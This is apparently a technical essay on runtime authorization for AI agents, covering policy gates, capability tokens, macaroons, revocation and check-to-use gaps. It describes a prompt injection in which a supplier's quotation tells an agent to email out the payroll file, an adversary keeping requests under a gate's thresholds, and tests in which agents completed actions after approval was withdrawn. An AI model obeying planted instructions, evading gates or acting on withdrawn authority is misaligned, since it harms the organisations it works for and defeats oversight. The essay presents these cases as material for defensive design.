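Surapani and colleagues describe agent systems that label data by its source and confidentiality, and carry those labels over to anything the agent produces from it. The labels can keep a gate from blocking messages that have no connection to a confidential file. But anything a model writes after reading the file might depend on it, so a cautious system would have to label all the model's later output as confidential too.

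### Adding history

Several designs from 2026 extend the two-state idea to longer sequences. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

where *A* is the agent, *P* the path of steps so far, *s* the proposed step and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the step breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ. Instructions in a prompt are not policies in this sense, because they make bad paths less likely without being able to block one.

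The gate can keep a short summary of an agent's path instead of rereading the whole path each time, which may run to thousands of steps. The summary might include the most sensitive data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues describe one policy that scores external messages by dividing the highest data sensitivity so far by the maximum on the scale. An agent whose most sensitive data so far was level 3 out of 5 would score 0.6 for any external message, and the company decides what score is too high.

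The shared record is needed to detect when two agents together break a rule. Banks, for example, keep advisers who know about pending deals apart from traders. If an advisory agent has read about a deal and then passes work to a trading agent, each may be acting within its own permissions. Only a record that covers both agents would show that information about the deal may have reached the trading side.

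The gate combines the scores of *n* policies as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, *v* is about 0.65, so the gate might refuse a step that no single policy rates as risky. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although the same fact may raise several of their scores. In the working system that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the scores are still severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against real violations. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

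In one of Fernandez's tests, an agent submitted 500 financial transfers, each acceptable by itself. A gate without memory approved all of them. A gate with the same scoring and a memory of earlier requests approved two automatically, escalated the next ones, and after eleven refused the rest. This confirms that the memory works as specified, but not that the blocked transfers were harmful. A company with 500 genuine invoices to pay would need different settings.

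Deciding how widely to count is also hard. An earlier version of Fernandez's system kept one tally for each agent, so a burst of harmless work could get an unrelated, important request refused. The newer version keeps a separate tally for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. But when several agents made the same request of one resource, each got two approvals, so fifty agents would get a hundred. This does limit coordinated activity, as Fernandez says, but a company that can tolerate only a fixed loss needs a single tally across all its agents.

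An agent that understands the scoring can also stay below the thresholds. Fernandez showed that an adversary with full knowledge of the formula could keep every request compliant, so the gate never refused any. A separate monitor detected the decline in refusals, which is a useful warning but doesn't block the requests.

### Limits on accumulated effects

Accumulated harm is easy to limit when it can be measured. To keep a running total of payments, the state machine only needs more memory, and "no more than £5,000 a day across all agents" is a safety property. The same goes for limits on the number of files deleted or customer records read.

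Information is harder to add up. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines someone's calendar, location, email and contacts to infer a relationship that appears in none of them. Database researchers faced a similar problem long ago, when people extracted protected facts through series of harmless-looking statistical queries. Their defences included auditing queries and adding noise to answers, but these do not work well for an agent that combines many kinds of source in ordinary language.

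Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the information an agent accumulates to what its original task required. They call this limit the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorization. A check on each call can't detect the harm from accumulating excess information, so a company would find it only in a later audit.

### Facts that an issuer can check for itself

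A monitor of the kind Schneider analysed observes only the program's own steps. A railway issuer also checks the state of the track, but needs only a few facts: which sections are occupied, how the points are set and how fast the train is moving. These facts are closely tied to the harm, because a collision is two trains in the same place. For software, how closely the facts an issuer can observe are tied to the possible harm varies from one action to another.

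| Proposed action | What the issuer can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume | Whether it is attached; whether a backup finished | Whether someone will want the data |
| Pay an invoice | The balance; the matching order; the supplier's account number | Whether the work was any good |
| Release new code | The version; test results; reviewers' approvals | What it will do in cases nobody tested |
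| Send an email | The recipient; the size and labels of attachments | Its purpose; how the recipient will take it |

Inventories and balances are the simplest to check, since the issuer can ask the cloud provider or the bank directly. For code, the issuer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, to confirm that the version about to go live is the one the reviewers approved. A dry run can show the size of an action beforehand. If an agent asks to delete "test accounts" and the dry run shows that this would remove 40,000 of the database's 41,000 customers, the issuer can refuse without knowing how the mistake arose. However, a dry run predicts effects only in the system that performs it, and other programs may react to the real deletion.

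An issuer judging the purpose of an email has little to go on except the agent's explanation. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model supplies the facts on which a rule depends, the decision depends on information from the system it is supposed to govern. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues more broadly that a written policy requirement protects no one if it can't be reliably observed or enforced, and it puts many social and ethical requirements in that group. Its tests used simulated trading, where much of what matters, such as position size and volatility, is already numerical.

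Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave, so a gate cannot always tell in advance what new code will do. An agent can also write a script and run it as a single tool call, which hides the script's individual actions from the gate. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such scripts in an isolated environment where each request a script makes to the operating system passes through the gate.

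Schneider describes another approach, *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. The issuer's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the issuer need not trust whoever wrote the program or the proof. The proof covers only rules that someone has stated precisely, such as which parts of memory the program may use. It would not show that a new refund policy treats customers fairly.

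### Whether the difference defeats the railway analogy

A critic could therefore argue that the railway pattern doesn't transfer to AI agents. It works for trains because a few measurements determine whether a movement is safe. Without such measurements, an issuer for AI agents would either approve actions blindly or rely on the agent's account of them, so it would provide no independent check.

One reply is that most tool calls do little harm, so only the consequential ones need an independent check. Surapani and colleagues propose matching the controls to the risk. In their scheme, low-risk reads need only narrow permissions and a log, and the receiving service checks medium-risk operations. A person approves external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and the release of new code.

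This reply works fairly well for payments, deletions and permission changes, because databases hold most of the relevant facts. But the high-risk tier also includes external messages and new code, and an issuer can't observe much of what matters about those. Concentrating on consequential actions reduces the number of checks but doesn't make the hardest ones easier. Low-risk reads must still be recorded, because the two-state gate has to detect when the agent first reads something confidential. For that to work, someone other than the agent has to label the data.

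A stronger reply is that the critic expects more of the issuer than railways do. A signalling centre rules out a short list of disasters without checking whether a journey is worthwhile or whether the freight matches its paperwork. An email gate can likewise restrict an agent to addresses in the customer database and block attachments marked confidential, without any information about why the agent is writing. A misleading email to a genuine customer would still pass, and preventing that would depend on the agent's own judgment or on a person who reads the message first.

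Railways could not easily check whether a track was occupied until engineers installed track circuits and axle counters. Software engineers can similarly make the effects of new code observable by releasing it to one per cent of users, measuring the errors and withdrawing the code if errors rise. The issuer still can't predict everything the code will do, but it can check how the code has behaved before allowing a wider release, at some risk to the first users. Holding an email for ten minutes gives the sender time to cancel it, but doesn't show how the recipient will respond.

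## Permissions carried as tokens in capability-based security

A designer can store Anderson's table of users and resources in two ways. Usually each resource keeps its own column, a list of who may do what to it. When an agent asks to delete volume 17, the storage service looks the agent up on volume 17's list. Alternatively, each program can keep its own row as a set of unforgeable tokens called *capabilities*. Each capability names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it in a stated way. The storage service doesn't need to know who is asking, because a program without the right token can't make the request.

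*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) traces the idea of carrying permissions as tokens to a design that Dennis and Van Horn presented in 1965 for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Tokens and access control lists can record the same permissions at any one moment, but they differ in how permissions change and in how programs refer to resources. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) cites these differences in rejecting as a myth the view, held by many people, that the two are equivalent.

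A capability both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. With an access control list, a program has to name the resource separately, for example with a file name, which anyone can write. These lists also work best when their entries seldom change, so in practice they refer to user accounts and not to individual running programs. This suits agents badly, because an agent may exist for a single task. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes the common workaround, which is to lend the agent a service account or a person's own credentials. In a capability system, a program that holds fifty tokens can start another program and give it just two of them, without an administrator creating an account.

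### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

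The user chose the file, and the compiler supplied the permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. Refusing every file in the compiler's own directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the compiler's authority and the user's, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

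With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a token for the output file instead of its name. The compiler uses that token to write debugging output and its own token to write statistics. A user without a token for the billing file cannot direct debugging output to it.

An agent with broad credentials can fail in the same way. Suppose an employee asks an agent with full access to their email and shared files to summarise a supplier's quotation. The quotation contains a line telling the reader to send the payroll file to an outside address. The agent requests the file, and the file server allows it because the employee may read that file. The agent then sends the email, which the employee may also do. Both checks are correct, as the operating system's check was at Tymshare, but the supplier chose the file and the address, and the employee's credentials supplied the permission. Surapani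 and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy for this reason.

In a capability design, the agent would start this job with one token to read the quotation and another to reply to the employee. The hostile line could still name the payroll file, but the agent could not open it without a token for that file.

Tokens protect a language model agent less well than they protected the compiler. The compiler's programmers decided once which token went with which output, and the code followed that decision every time. A language model reads the task and the hostile document as one stretch of text and chooses a token again at each step. If the job involves both payroll and an outside accountant, the agent needs tokens for both, and a sentence planted in the document might cause it to send the accountant every salary when the job called only for totals.

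Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities make it possible to avoid this kind of confusion. They warn about a holder who finds a door locked and tries every key on the ring. An agent that is refused and then looks for another credential does much the same.

### Passing on less than one holds

Suppose the agent with the grant for forty storage volumes starts two sub-agents to share the work. It can give each a token for twenty volumes and keep the rest of its powers. Passing on a weaker permission than one holds is called *attenuation*.

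Surapani and colleagues expect authority to shrink at every step of a well-formed delegation chain. They also point out that a sub-agent may arrive with its own credentials, memory and hidden instructions, and that chains can branch and merge. Merging complicates the expectation that authority shrinks. If one parent gives a sub-agent a token to read payroll and another gives it a token to email customers, each has passed on less than it held, but the sub-agent can do something that neither parent could have done alone.

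Miller distinguishes a program's *permission*, which covers what it may do directly, from its *authority*, which also covers what it can get other programs to do. A program with no permission to change the password file still has authority over it if another program will make whatever changes it requests. Similarly, a sub-agent without a deletion token may be able to persuade its parent to delete something.

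How far that authority extends depends on the program in the middle. If it is a short piece of ordinary code, an engineer can read it and confirm that it passes on only harmless requests. For programs that nobody can vouch for, Miller's safe method considers only which routes of access exist and assumes that every one of them may be used. Nobody can read a language model and confirm what it will refuse, so a cautious designer would treat all the agents that can exchange messages as a single agent holding all their tokens. As Miller says, this method rejects many arrangements that would have been safe.

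### Taking a token back

Nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it, so an issuer who may want to revoke one has to plan for that before granting it. Miller describes a method that Redell published in 1974, in which the issuer gives the agent a token for a small forwarding program instead of a token for the storage system. The forwarder passes requests on only while a switch controlled by the issuer is on. Turning the switch off also disables any copies the agent has given to sub-agents, since every copy leads to the same forwarder.

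This fails if the storage system's replies contain direct tokens, as when a request to list the volumes returns a token for each one. Miller's remedy is a *membrane*, which puts a forwarder around every token that crosses in either direction and connects all the forwarders to one switch. A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because turning off the switch can't take back what an agent has already read, such as the figures in a payroll file.

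The system in *Five Primitives* combines a switch of this kind with credentials that expire within minutes. It checks the switch at every authorization, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next action, even if the credential is still valid. The developers note that this check has to be fast because every request goes through it.

### Building a grant as a macaroon

Macaroons are a practical kind of token that a holder can restrict but not widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them (*Macaroons*, 2014) to replace the simple secrets that websites use to recognise a logged-in user. A macaroon carries a list of *caveats*, conditions that must all hold when someone uses it.

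The construction relies on HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. If *k* is a secret key known only to the service that will check the token, and *id* is a public identifier for that key, then

sig₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

Each signature serves as the key for the next one. Suppose the gateway in front of the company's cloud account holds *k* and issues the grant for the forty volumes:

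- sig₀ = HMAC(*k*, "grant 7731")
- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "operation = delete")
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "volume is between 1 and 40")
- sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, "time is before 14:05")

The finished token contains the identifier, the three caveats in plain text and sig₃, but none of the earlier signatures. A holder can add a fourth caveat, because that requires only sig₃. It would need sig₂, which it has never had, to remove the time limit. The gateway can verify the token by recomputing the chain of signatures from *k* and comparing the result with the signature it receives.

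The agent can thus copy its token for a sub-agent and add the caveat "volume is between 1 and 20", without contacting the gateway. It must hand over only the new version, since anyone who also has the old one can use that instead. A sub-agent that adds "volume is between 1 and 100" gains nothing, because the earlier limits still apply.

So far, the grant doesn't require the volumes to be unattached and backed up. Suppose a separate checking program has access to the cloud provider's inventory and the backup system. A *third-party caveat* makes the grant useless without a statement from that checker. It works as follows:

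1. Before handing over the grant, the gateway picks a random key *r*. It encrypts *r* and the condition "unattached and backed up" so that only the checker can read them. The result is *c*.
2. The gateway also encrypts *r* using sig₃ as the key, which gives *v*. It doesn't have to store *r*, because it can always recompute sig₃ and decrypt *v*.
3. It adds both to the chain, sig₄ = HMAC(sig₃, *v* :: *c*), where :: joins two pieces of text. The agent receives the token with sig₄ and never has sig₃ or *r*.
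4. To delete volume 23, the agent sends *c* and the volume number to the checker. The checker decrypts *c* and looks up the volume for itself. If the condition holds, it returns a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, whose chain starts from *r*: d₀ = HMAC(*r*, *c*), d₁ = HMAC(d₀, "volume = 23"), d₂ = HMAC(d₁, "time is before 14:02:10").
5. The agent replaces d₂ with a hash of d₂ and sig₄ together, which ties the discharge to this one grant. It sends the grant and the discharge to the gateway with its request.
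6. The gateway recomputes the first chain from *k*, recovers *r* from *v*, recomputes the discharge and compares every caveat with the request and the clock.

(In the published construction, every caveat has the two-part form in step 3. For ordinary caveats *v* is zero, and the short formula leaves it out.)

The agent carries the checker's statement but can't create one, because it never has *r*. If it asks about volume 7 and then tries to delete volume 23, the gateway rejects the request. Signed evidence gives Salfeld-Nebgen's hub the same protection.

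In a Python prototype, Birgisson and colleagues measured 55 microseconds to add a caveat and 96 to verify a macaroon, which is fast enough for a checker to issue statements that last only seconds. Such short lifetimes narrow the check-to-use gap to seconds but don't close it. A macaroon also works any number of times until it expires. Reuse is harmless for deleting a volume, but for a payment the gateway would have to record which grants it had already accepted.

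### Capabilities compared with movement authorities

A macaroon with only its first three caveats is an ordinary capability with a time limit. The table compares capabilities in general with the authority a train receives.

| Property | Plain capability | Movement authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Any program that obtains it | One train |
| Exclusive | No. Two agents can both hold tokens to delete volume 23 | Yes. Two trains' permissions never overlap |
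| Expires | Only if someone adds a limit | It ends at a fixed point, and a section of it may also have a timer |
| Verifiable without contacting the issuer | By anyone if it uses public-key signatures; an HMAC macaroon only by the service that made it | Yes. Equipment on the train enforces it |
| Reflects current state | No. It records a past decision | Yes when issued, and the track then stays reserved |

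The most serious difference is that nothing checks the current state when a capability is used. The capability stays valid even if circumstances have changed, just as a key still opens a door after somebody has moved in.

The two designs combine well because they limit different things. The long-lived capability sets the most the agent can ever do in this job. The discharge acts as the movement authority, confirming that one particular action is acceptable now. If the checker doesn't respond, the agent gets no discharge and can't proceed, which is also the railway's default.

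Macaroons contain no locking mechanism, so making a grant exclusive takes more work. The storage system would have to reserve volume 23, as a railway reserves track, until the agent deleted it or the discharge expired. Tying a grant to one holder is easier, because a caveat can require requests to come from a particular network address or from a program that can prove it has a particular private key.

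### Objections to capabilities

Critics have long argued that capabilities cannot be revoked. Miller and colleagues reply with Redell's forwarder. In a mailing-list message quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter complained that their paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. That complaint seems unfair for revocation, because Miller's dissertation builds the forwarder as an ordinary program from features the 1965 design already had. For agents, the practical difficulty is that someone must set up the forwarder in advance. Turning it off does not disable a stray administrator key that gives direct access to the cloud account.

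The confinement objection is that a holder can pass its token to anyone. Miller and colleagues reply that, in what they call object-capability systems, a program can send a token only to a program it already has a capability to reach. An untrusted program therefore can't receive a token if no chain of capabilities leads from the token's holder to that program.

Miller and colleagues also examine an attack that Boebert described in 1984. A program with low clearance has a token to write to a shared area of memory, and it stores the token in that area. A program with high clearance may read the area, so it picks up the token and uses it to copy secrets to where the low-clearance program can read them. The attack fails in most capability systems because they keep tokens and data apart, so permission to read data doesn't include permission to pick up tokens. They accept that Boebert's result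 holds where a system can't tell the two apart, as when a token is a string of characters.

Macaroons and the keys that cloud services issue are strings, so an agent that can read its own token can paste it into an email, a log or a public code repository. The confinement objection therefore still holds for many agents.

One remedy is for the harness to store the real tokens and show the model only a label such as "grant 3", which does not work anywhere else. This is close to the 1965 design, in which the operating system kept each program's capabilities in a protected list and the program referred to them by number. A caveat that ties the token to one holder also makes a leaked copy useless. But neither measure stops an agent from using its token on someone else's behalf.

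Another objection is that tokens are harder to audit, which isn't among the myths that Miller and colleagues discuss. An access list kept with volume 17 shows who can delete it, whereas tokens for the volume could be anywhere. Miller answers that such a list is less complete than it looks. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone permitted to use a resource, but it would omit anyone who reached the resource through a forwarder. The same gap exists in list-based systems such as Unix, where one program can also act for another.

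This shows that lists have the problem too, but it doesn't solve it for tokens. A company with hundreds of agents still can't easily find out which of them could delete volume 17 today. If every deletion goes through a gateway that records the agent's own identity, the company can at least find out which agent deleted it afterward. But if an agent is lent a person's credentials, the log shows the person instead of the agent.

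### Proposals for agent tokens

Macaroons have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) gives as a reason not to use them. Madden also shows that their caveats can carry fields from OAuth, the usual protocol for giving one application limited access to another.

*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 31 August 2026, proposes a token designed for agents. The draft is one person's working document and has no status as a standard. In this design, a customer keeps a secret root and uses it to compute a separate signing key for each action, based on an exact description of the operation, the resource and the time window. An agent that holds the key for one action can't work out the root or the key for any other action. Anyone with the public record of the action can verify the signature offline.

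The draft's second version adds a check, called *legitimacy*, on the present state of the world. In McPhillips's example, a robot has a signed instruction to pick up trolley 4 at bay 7, but someone has moved the trolley to bay 4. The signature is still valid, and the robot can see where the trolley now is, but its own observation isn't enough to get it a new permission. The warehouse's tracking feed and a dock safety controller both confirm the new position. A separate evaluator then denies the old command, a planning program proposes a new one for bay 4, and the evaluator allows it.

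The draft closely matches the combination of capability and movement authority, and its issuer relies on evidence from outside the agent. However, much of this is optional. Under the draft, an agent *should not* be the final judge of its own authority, and a verifier *may* check legitimacy. In Internet standards, "should not" marks a recommendation and "may" marks a free choice. A company could therefore follow the draft, verify only signatures and let the robot drive to an empty bay. McPhillips also warns that an offline check can't detect a signature that someone has already used. The draft describes working software but reports no tests of it.

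## Delay, expiry and revocation when permission is granted in real time

A token that a gate verifies offline may be out of date or already withdrawn. Asking the issuer before every action fixes much of this, but the agent then has to wait. A designer therefore has to weigh waiting time, the harm from acting on a stale answer, and the harm an agent can do before a withdrawal takes effect.

### Waiting for an answer

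Suppose a task takes 400 tool calls and the agent needs permission for each one. The delays below are illustrative assumptions.

| Who or what decides | Assumed delay | Added to the task |
|---|---|---|
| A program applying written rules | 10 ms on every call | 4 seconds |
| A second language model | 1 second on every call | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| A person, for 2% of calls | 5 minutes on each of 8 calls | 40 minutes |

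The agent is slow even without permission checks. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), which describes an access-control proxy for agent tools, gives a model's typical response time as between half a second and 30 seconds. If each step takes 5 seconds, the 400 steps take 33 minutes. The rule check adds 0.2% to that time, and the model-based check adds 20%.

Applying the rules takes almost no time. Fernandez's prototype needs less than a microsecond, but it must first look up the agent's history. When Fernandez made that lookup take 5 ms, throughput fell from 920,000 to 470 requests a second. An issuer that checks the state of the world relies even more on lookups, so its speed depends mostly on the inventory or backup system it queries.

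With a large investment, a central service can check permissions quickly even at high volume. By 2019, Google's Zanzibar, which checks permissions across the company's products, ran on more than 10,000 servers and handled up to 4.2 million checks a second. Of the checks that could use data a few seconds old, 95% took less than 10 ms.

Distance also adds delay. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It reports 0.39 ms for a call within one machine and estimates about 30 ms for a call to a server elsewhere in the same region, or 12 seconds over 400 calls. Heavier traffic does not necessarily increase the delay. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), the delay added by a company's gateway barely changed when the load doubled.

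Gates that use a model are slower. The one in *Governed MCP* (2026) takes 358 ms per check, which comes to 2 minutes 23 seconds for the task's 400 calls. It can handle about 2.8 calls a second, which is enough for one agent but not for fifteen that each make a call every five seconds. *Gate AI* (2026) reports a median of 53 ms but a mean of 104 ms, because about a tenth of requests need a second analysis. The mean is the better guide to a long task and gives 42 seconds for the same 400 calls. Those measurements leave out cold starts and sudden bursts of traffic.

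Sometimes most of the delay comes from work other than the permission decision. *GatewayBench* (2026) found that an average call through different gateways took from 0.1 to 5.4 seconds, including the tool's own work. The slowest gateway returned long lists of available tools on every call. Record-keeping can also cause delay. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a log in which each signed entry depends on the one before, so requests queue while the gate signs. Its developers suggest answering as soon as the decision is safely stored and signing shortly afterwards, which leaves a short period in which someone could alter the record undetected.

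Human approval takes 40 minutes only if someone is always free to answer. If ten agents run this task and share a reviewer who spends five minutes on each request, the 80 requests take 6 hours 40 minutes. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than people can review as they happen. Errico would let a gate not only allow or deny an action but also defer it until more information or a reviewer is available. The agent can meanwhile work on something else if the rest of the task doesn't depend on that action.

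### Acting on an answer that has gone stale

Waiting for approval lengthens the check-to-use gap, which is the time between the issuer's check and the agent's action. An engineer attached volume 23 during that gap, after the issuer had checked it. If a reviewer takes five minutes to approve a request, its information is at least five minutes old when the agent acts.

Even without a permission gate, agents leave a gap between checking information and acting on it, because a model may spend seconds processing one tool's result before it calls the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. This created an opportunity for error, but the study did not measure how often the information changes in practice. In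 a group of messaging tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Combining the two calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer ran between them. Rewording the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.

A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes later work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents. A web page can change after the agent decides what to click but before it clicks.

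The permission can also lapse during the gap. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered.

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice when the owner withdraws approval or changes a relevant fact partway through a task. In 36 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 when not told of the change. When told, they did so in one run and zero runs, respectively. The agents' own judgment therefore worked well in these tests when they had current information.

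However, a notice may arrive too late for the agent to use. In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, a model requests an action, a person approves it, and the framework carries it out without consulting the model again. In 23 runs where circumstances changed before execution, all 28 actions went ahead without valid authority. In matching runs, a gate that rechecked authority at execution refused all 28. Better judgment in the model would not have helped, because the model had no further turn before the actions were carried out.

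#### Rechecking and conditional writes

The simplest remedy is to check again just before acting. In *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, an approval covers one exact action, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Before a program publishes a quiz, for instance, it checks that the files and recipients match what the reviewer saw and that no student has started. If either check fails, the program must prepare a new request.

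But a recheck followed by a separate action still leaves a gap between the two. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a PostgreSQL database and operations such as deleting files and granting access. A second program changed the data right after the check, the worst possible moment. With a separate check, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. When the database performed the check and the change in a single step, none did.

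A *conditional write* combines the check and the action in a single step. The agent's request becomes "delete volume 23 if it is still unattached", and the storage system allows nothing to happen between the test and the deletion. Often the system tests a version number that rises whenever the record changes, and the write succeeds only if the number is the same as when the agent read the record.

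A gate must also let safe actions through. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes measuring two probabilities:

- the probability that an action goes ahead when the current state no longer permits it
- the probability that an action goes ahead when the current state does permit it

A gate that refuses everything does perfectly on the first and fails completely on the second.

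Version checks often block actions that are still safe. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the version check blocked the action 80% of the time when the change was harmless, such as an update to an audit field, while a condition that named the relevant facts never did. Across all trials, the named condition led to safe completion in 74.4%, compared with 38.1% for the version check. But it missed all five hazards that the researchers had deliberately left out of its list. The median time for each check was below 0.2 ms. Naming the facts is the better choice when a designer knows exactly what makes a deletion safe, and otherwise the version check is more cautious.

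The version number must come from the program surrounding the agent, not from the agent itself. Zheng and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini, a small model, misreported the version number it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the stale action went through. The model's unsafe rate was 14.7%, but it fell to zero when the surrounding program recorded the number.

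A conditional write can test only facts that the storage system holds. If another service holds the approvals, withdrawing one doesn't change the volume's version number. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for one exact change, and the storage system uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the write can happen no later than *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the reservation is issued. Until then, the reservation remains valid even if the owner withdraws the approval.

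Giving permissions a very short lifetime blocks useful work. In one test, sixteen workers sharing a single program took a median of 342 ms to use their reservations, so almost none met a 100 ms limit. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 ms and more than 95% succeeded.

#### Fencing tokens

A *fencing token* is a number that rises with every new grant. The resource records the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. Suppose agent A gets grant 33 for a storage volume and then freezes. Its grant expires, and the issuer gives grant 34 to agent B, which starts writing data to the volume with requests marked 34. Agent A then resumes, still treating its grant as valid, and sends a deletion marked 33. The storage system rejects the deletion because it has already received 34.

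This works even if the clocks are wrong. But if agent B had not yet used its grant, the storage system would have had no record of the number 34 and would have accepted the deletion. An issuer that wants to cancel a grant immediately must therefore send the new number directly to the resource.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a similar number, called an authority epoch. In its example, the system approves a trading order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. The agent's trading limit then shrinks and the epoch becomes 42. When the order leaves the queue, the gate rejects it, and the agent needs a new authorization.

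Conditional writes and fencing tokens work only if the resource supports them. If an outside service supports neither, the gate can only do an ordinary recheck of the permission, which leaves a small gap between the check and the action.

### Withdrawing a grant

A lease is a grant that lapses at a fixed time unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. During a ten-second lease, the server would not let anyone change the file without the holder's consent, so the workstation could safely use its own copy. If the workstation crashed, anyone who wanted to change the file had to wait at most until the lease ran out. The lease reserved the file for a limited time, much as a railway reserves track.

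On Gray and Cheriton's workload, a lease of only ten seconds cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what it would have been if workstations had checked with the server every time they used a copy. Total server traffic was less than 5% higher than with leases that never expired.

An issuer can use expiry in the same way to limit a token that services verify offline. If the token has *T* seconds left when the issuer decides to revoke it, the clocks may differ by *ε* seconds and the agent takes *v* actions a second, the agent can still take up to

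*v*(*T* + *ε*)

actions. At two actions a second with 300 seconds left, that is 600 actions, plus two for every second of clock error. The error does harm only in one direction. If the service's clock is slow, it accepts expired tokens, but if its clock is fast, the agent merely has to renew early.

A shorter lifetime means the issuer has to handle more renewal requests. If *N* agents renew every *T* seconds, they make *N*/*T* requests a second. The table assumes 10,000 agents that each take two actions a second, and ignores clock error.

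| Token lifetime | Most actions one agent can take after revocation | Requests to the issuer per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (check every action) | Only one already under way | 20,000 |
| 1 second | 2 | 10,000 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 1,000 |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 333 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 33 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 3 |

For the five timed lifetimes, the product of the last two columns is about 20,000, so cutting the exposure to a tenth multiplies the load by ten. A well-built rule engine could handle any of these loads. The model-based gate in *Governed MCP* handles 2.8 checks a second, so it would need about 120 copies to handle renewals every 30 seconds and more than 7,000 to check every action. Short lifetimes also leave less time to repair a broken issuer. With 30-second tokens, an outage stops every agent within half a minute.

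Shortening a token's lifetime can backfire when people approve the renewals. Surapani and colleagues warn that requesting approval too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which may last far longer than the tokens they replace. A token can also expire during a job or remain valid after the job ends.

#### Limiting the number of actions

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that fast agents should get permission for a fixed number of actions rather than a fixed period of time. An agent with 50 actions left can take at most 50 after revocation, however fast it works. Parakhin simulated an agent that performed 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time. A lease that expired after 60 ticks allowed 6,000 unauthorized actions, a revocation message that took five ticks to arrive allowed 500, and a limit of 50 actions allowed 50.

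These results follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. In a second scenario with much slower agents, all the methods allowed between about 15 and 35 unauthorized actions, so the choice of method mattered little. Parakhin also concedes that a hijacked agent could choose the 50 most harmful actions. The 50-action limit also depends on a shared count. If five services verify the same token offline without one, the agent could take 250 actions.

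#### Work that outlives the token

Services can check online whether a token is still valid instead of waiting for it to expire. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation extremely hard or even impossible when services verify tokens entirely offline, but an online check brings back the delay. Services can also check every token from which the current one derives, which lets an issuer cancel permission for a whole branch of sub-agents at once. This check takes longer as the chain of delegation grows.

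A successful revocation may not stop the work. As Zhu and Wang explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent may have queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider before an operator cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's program has exited. The queued job can still turn the reservation into a purchase, because another program carries it out and no longer needs the token.

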